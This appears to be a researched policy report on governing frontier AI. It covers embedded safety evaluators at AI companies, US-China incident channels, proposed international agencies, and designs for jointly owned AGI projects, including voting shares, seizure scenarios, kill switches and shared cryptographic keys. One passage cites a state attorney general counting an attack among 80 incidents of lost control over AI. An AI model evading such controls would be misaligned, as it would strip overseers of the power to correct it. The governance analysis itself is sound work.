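Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with an employee who isn't on an approved list. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes a condition that Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz concludes that the programme plausibly meets the White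 House accord but falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

METR's team at Anthropic has better day-to-day access than IAEA inspectors get at most plants, where routine visits cover only agreed points. But the companies choose who evaluates them. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank regulation, in which officials work permanently inside the largest banks, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its regulator. So far, pressure that a company can't refuse has come from domestic law. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general claimed that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

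### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In late September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In November, Bessent said that each side would use the channel to warn the other promptly about serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. He also warned that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

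Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported more generally that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions inspection, so each government would have to trust what the other chose to report. WHO also relies largely on what states choose to report, and in January 2020 China withheld information despite a legal duty to share it.

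This is still a reasonable place to start. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but did not accept on-site inspections of missiles until 1987.

### Proposals for an agency

Almost two-thirds of the leaders who spoke at the UN General Assembly in September raised AI, according to an internal UN count cited by Regroup Playbook. Their proposals included a UN convention (Türkiye), a framework convention (Singapore), global principles (Britain), and mandatory testing and incident reporting (Germany and Singapore). China had earlier proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) presents that proposal as a contribution to global governance. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies also asked the US government to support an international effort to build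 tools for slowing the automation of AI research.

The declaration led by Finland and Norway, now backed by more than 30 countries, came closest to proposing an agency. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarises an article by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, reports that more than 30 leaders endorsed creating an international AI agency. Regroup Playbook describes the text more cautiously, as a call to build on existing UN mechanisms while exploring whether a new institution is needed. No government appears to have proposed a draft treaty that would give AI inspectors a right of entry.

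LaForge and Orr suggest a way to begin without the two leading powers. India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members could together bar companies from selling AI systems in their markets unless the companies accepted testing before release and independent audits. LaForge and Orr want these countries to prepare a common position for a summit in Geneva in June 2027. Their plan would give an agency a penalty that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, but it would cover only systems that companies want to sell abroad. The governments would also have to accept going without the best models if an American or Chinese company refused.

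## Could an international body hold frontier AI itself?

Even the strictest inspectorate would leave AI systems with the companies that built them. Some researchers want an international body to build and keep the most capable systems itself, much as the Baruch Plan would have put an international body in charge of bomb material. No such body exists for AI, and several of the proposals leave out the parts that governments would dispute most.

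### The main designs

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes giving an international consortium a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do most kinds of work at least as well as people. Member states would ban everyone else's training runs above a set amount of computation and require cloud providers to block them. The suggested limit is 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a month's work for a thousand leading chips of 2023, so the ban would affect many firms besides the largest.

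The consortium would work at one heavily guarded site in a neutral country such as Singapore, on machines cut off from the internet. It would first try to build provably safe systems as capable as existing ones, and would stop if it couldn't. States could join the ban and share the benefits without seeing the most sensitive research. Hausenloy and colleagues set no voting rule and leave political feasibility aside. *Taking control* (2023), which restates the plan, also has the consortium prevent others from building advanced AI illegally, so it would help enforce its own monopoly.

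"CERN for AI" is a much vaguer idea. According to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, the Simon Institute found the label applied to 14 proposals and three existing projects, which range from an institute for testing models to a joint effort to build them. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) describes a European version that would build models and cost €30–35 billion over three years, mostly for data centres. Britain, Switzerland and Canada could join from the start. Political representatives of the member states would sit on its board, because a board that looked neutral might only encourage covert influence.

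As its models became more dangerous, this laboratory would stop publishing the weights and license them to approved firms, then later run the models itself and sell access. It would be the sole holder of a system only at the last stage, because firms that license the weights have a copy too. Europe is a long way from building such a laboratory. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind the blueprint, hopes that RAISE, a European Commission scheme for AI in science, could become its research hub. The Science|Business opinion article *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of what is needed.

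The philosopher William MacAskill prefers Intelsat, the jointly owned satellite system, as a model. His draft treaty appears in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan would not be among them, to make it easier for China to join later. Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ operations. The project would own the models but hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to develop them. MacAskill calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

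Ho and colleagues suggest two bodies that might hold much less. Their Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop advanced systems and give access to countries that lack them. A system powerful enough to be worth sharing may also be dangerous to share, so the Collaborative might have to exclude some states. Their AI Safety Project would bring researchers together to make AI more reliable, using models that companies lend it. The companies would worry that researchers might copy the weights or collect a model's answers to imitate it. But researchers can test for dangerous abilities without having the weights, and those who study a model's internal workings may not need the newest one, so the project could do useful work while holding little that anyone would want to seize.

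| Design | Who owns the weights | Where the machines stand | Who can order their use | How members vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Presumably the consortium | One neutral site, or fewer than ten linked laboratories | Not specified | Not specified |
| CERN for AI (European version) | The laboratory, until it publishes or licenses them | A central hub and computing centres elsewhere | The executive director; the states' board for major releases | Partly by investment, with a supermajority for major decisions |
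| Intelsat for AGI | The project | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | The states' board, through hired companies | By share of ownership, 52% for the United States |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | The Collaborative or its suppliers | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| AI Safety Project | Mainly the companies | Not specified | Researchers, within agreements with the companies | Not specified |

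### Counting the votes

Intelsat's first agreement, in 1964, gave the United States 60.1% of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. But for 14 kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5% from other members, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. On budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. This was exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, reports that members made most decisions unanimously anyway.

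MacAskill's AGI project would give the United States 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. It would reserve 10% for countries that keep to the rules and sell the remaining 23% to later members. Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States could take most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes. The founders together would have 67%, just enough to pass these without anyone else.

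Companies may buy equity too, but without voting rights. Suppose companies bought the whole 23%, and only equity with voting rights counted:

52 ÷ 77 ≈ 67.5%

The United States would then have a two-thirds majority by itself, as it would on the first day, before the project had sold any of the 23%. MacAskill's summary also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, which would stop the United States from deciding alone, but his draft treaty omits this condition. The omission is probably an oversight, but it would give one government the power that the two-thirds rule is meant to deny it.

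The allies might accept poor terms at first if they expected better ones later. Intelsat's members did, and in 1973 a new agreement capped the American share at 40%. The AGI treaty likewise promises new arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 at the latest. That promise is less valuable to the allies than Intelsat's was, because people in the 1960s expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, whereas a country that had largely controlled AGI for five years might be even further ahead. Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to give up later influence if its dominance is growing.

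### When the host state wants control

Suppose this project exists, and its newest system is running in data centres in Texas, Germany and Japan. A war breaks out in the Pacific, and the American president orders the Texas site to work only for the US armed forces.

The charter would forbid this. Deployment is a major decision, so the president would need two-thirds of the votes and, under the stricter version, the support of six founders. But the other members together have only 48% of the votes, so they couldn't pass even an ordinary resolution against the United States. They could go to an international court and wait years for a judgment. International organisations usually have legal protection from the host's police, but a 1945 US law lets the president withdraw it by executive order. Another law, the Defense Production Act, lets the government make American companies put its orders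 first, and the company running the system would probably be American.

The guards would probably be American too, since host states have guarded nearly everything dangerous that international bodies have owned. Even a foreign guard force would be outnumbered, and the host would control the roads, electricity and network cables. Engineers might do more than guards by refusing to work, but those who were American citizens could face prosecution.

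MacAskill wants the data centres to have kill switches that the leaders of all the founding countries can use, which would give the other members some physical means of resistance. As host, the US government could cut the cables before the signal arrived, so the machines would have to shut down by themselves unless the members kept renewing their permission. If each permission lasted a day, the US would still have plenty of time to copy the weights. Copying a trillion weights takes more than four hours over a one-gigabit connection, but less than three minutes over a 100-gigabit link inside the data centre. After the data centre shut down, the US could run the copy on other American chips, of which there are plenty.

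After that, the allies could keep their own half of the machines running, recall their researchers, and stop supplying chip-making equipment. These steps would mostly delay the next system. In a Pacific war, several founders would depend on American forces for their defence, so the allies might not take these steps at all, and the president might well get the six consents just by asking.

A small neutral host like Singapore would be less tempted to seize the system, but also less able to stop a great power from doing so. An AI project could instead keep a full copy of the weights in each founding country, much as the 1946 plan would have spread out its nuclear plants. But each copy would give spies another target, and the country with the most chips would still gain the most from its copy.

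### Keys held by several states

MacAskill also suggests encrypting the weights and giving each founder a part, so that nobody can decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agree. The mathematics for this has existed since 1979, when the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method called secret sharing. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three states should be able to recover it. A trusted computer picks a random line that starts at 7, such as:

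y = 7 + 4x

It gives the states the points at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Two points fix the line, so any two states can trace it back to 7. A state with one point learns nothing, because lines through that point can start anywhere. Real systems use much larger numbers and a slightly different arithmetic. To require six of nine founders, the computer would use a curve that takes six points to fix. Any four founders could then block access by refusing.

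Organisations already use shared keys like this. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, keeps a master key that it can use only when at least three of seven volunteers from around the world are present. Both sites where it keeps the key are in the United States, but a government that seized them would gain little, because network operators could stop trusting the key.

This protects stored weights well, but a model has to be decrypted to run, and whoever controls the machines may then be able to copy it. Some chips keep data encrypted outside a sealed area of the processor, so that even the owner of the building can't read it. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD processors. They also used the keys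 to bypass the protections on Nvidia's AI chips. The attack requires physical access, which a host state would have.

Several computers can also run a model together without any of them seeing the whole model. In 2023, Dong and colleagues' system *PUMA* took about five minutes to produce one token, or word fragment, this way from a model with seven billion weights. Newer methods are faster, but a model with a trillion weights is more than a hundred times as large. Shared custody is therefore mature for a stored model but doubtful for one running on a host's machines. For a large running model protected by cryptography alone, it is too slow to be practical.

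Members would also have to check that the locks could not be secretly bypassed. In a study of American cooperation on nuclear safety, which Hatz reviews, Ding found that sharing complex security technology takes a lot of trust because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Members would therefore need considerable trust in each other before they could rely on the locks, even though the locks are designed for governments that lack that trust.

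### Does sharing control spread power or concentrate it?

MacAskill argues for a shared project mainly because no country should end up controlling superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Each member would fear losing out to the others and so demand checks on the project. He also thinks that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so a coalition is safer than relying on whoever leads one country. A monopoly would let the project pause for months at a dangerous point without a rival overtaking it. The members could also forbid it to build an AI loyal to one country or person.

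But that monopoly also means that anyone who took over the project would face no competitors, because the treaty would have banned them. Taking over one leading AI company today would still leave rivals with similar systems. A mistake in the project's safety methods might also go unnoticed for longer. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that several research groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety.

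*Taking control* says a consortium would give the world "democratic oversight" of powerful AI. It is hard to see how voters would exercise that oversight, because delegates would answer to governments, as they do on the IAEA's Board, and much of their discussion would be secret. The nine founding countries of MacAskill's project have about 9% of the world's population, and delegates representing the other 91% could not form a majority. He accepts that this is unjust to most people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to put any international limit on American control. Petropoulos and colleagues propose publishing parts of the internal audits and protecting whistleblowers. That would help the public discover misconduct, but only governments could dismiss the people responsible.

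Which side is right depends mostly on what would happen without the project. If one company or government were about to gain a lead that nobody could close, sharing control among nine countries would be an improvement, even if the United States held 52% of the votes. But a developer with such a lead would have the least reason to share it. If several developers were likely to stay close together, merging them would create the concentration of power that the project was meant to prevent.

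MacAskill thinks the United States might still join to split the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Its allies could also threaten to withhold equipment or start their own project. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), Martinet, Abecassis and colleagues propose a project for mid-sized economies that would not have a monopoly. They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Seizing this project would not give anyone control of all advanced AI, but the project would add another competitor to the race. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that a new laboratory would stay two or three generations behind the leading developers unless they paused.

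### Whom does the public trust?

People seem to trust a group of states more than either leading AI power. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. The comparison favours the EU somewhat, because nine of the countries are EU members and China was not in the survey. Trust in people's own governments ranged from 89% in India to 44% in the United States and 22% in Greece.

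Regulating AI is a different job from owning it. An older American survey, Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), asked 2,000 people whom they trusted to develop AI. Americans, whose government would have to give up some control to an international body, trusted university researchers (50%) and the US military (49%) more than an international research organisation like CERN. Neither survey asked whether a single body should own the most powerful systems, and the American answers date from 2018, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT.
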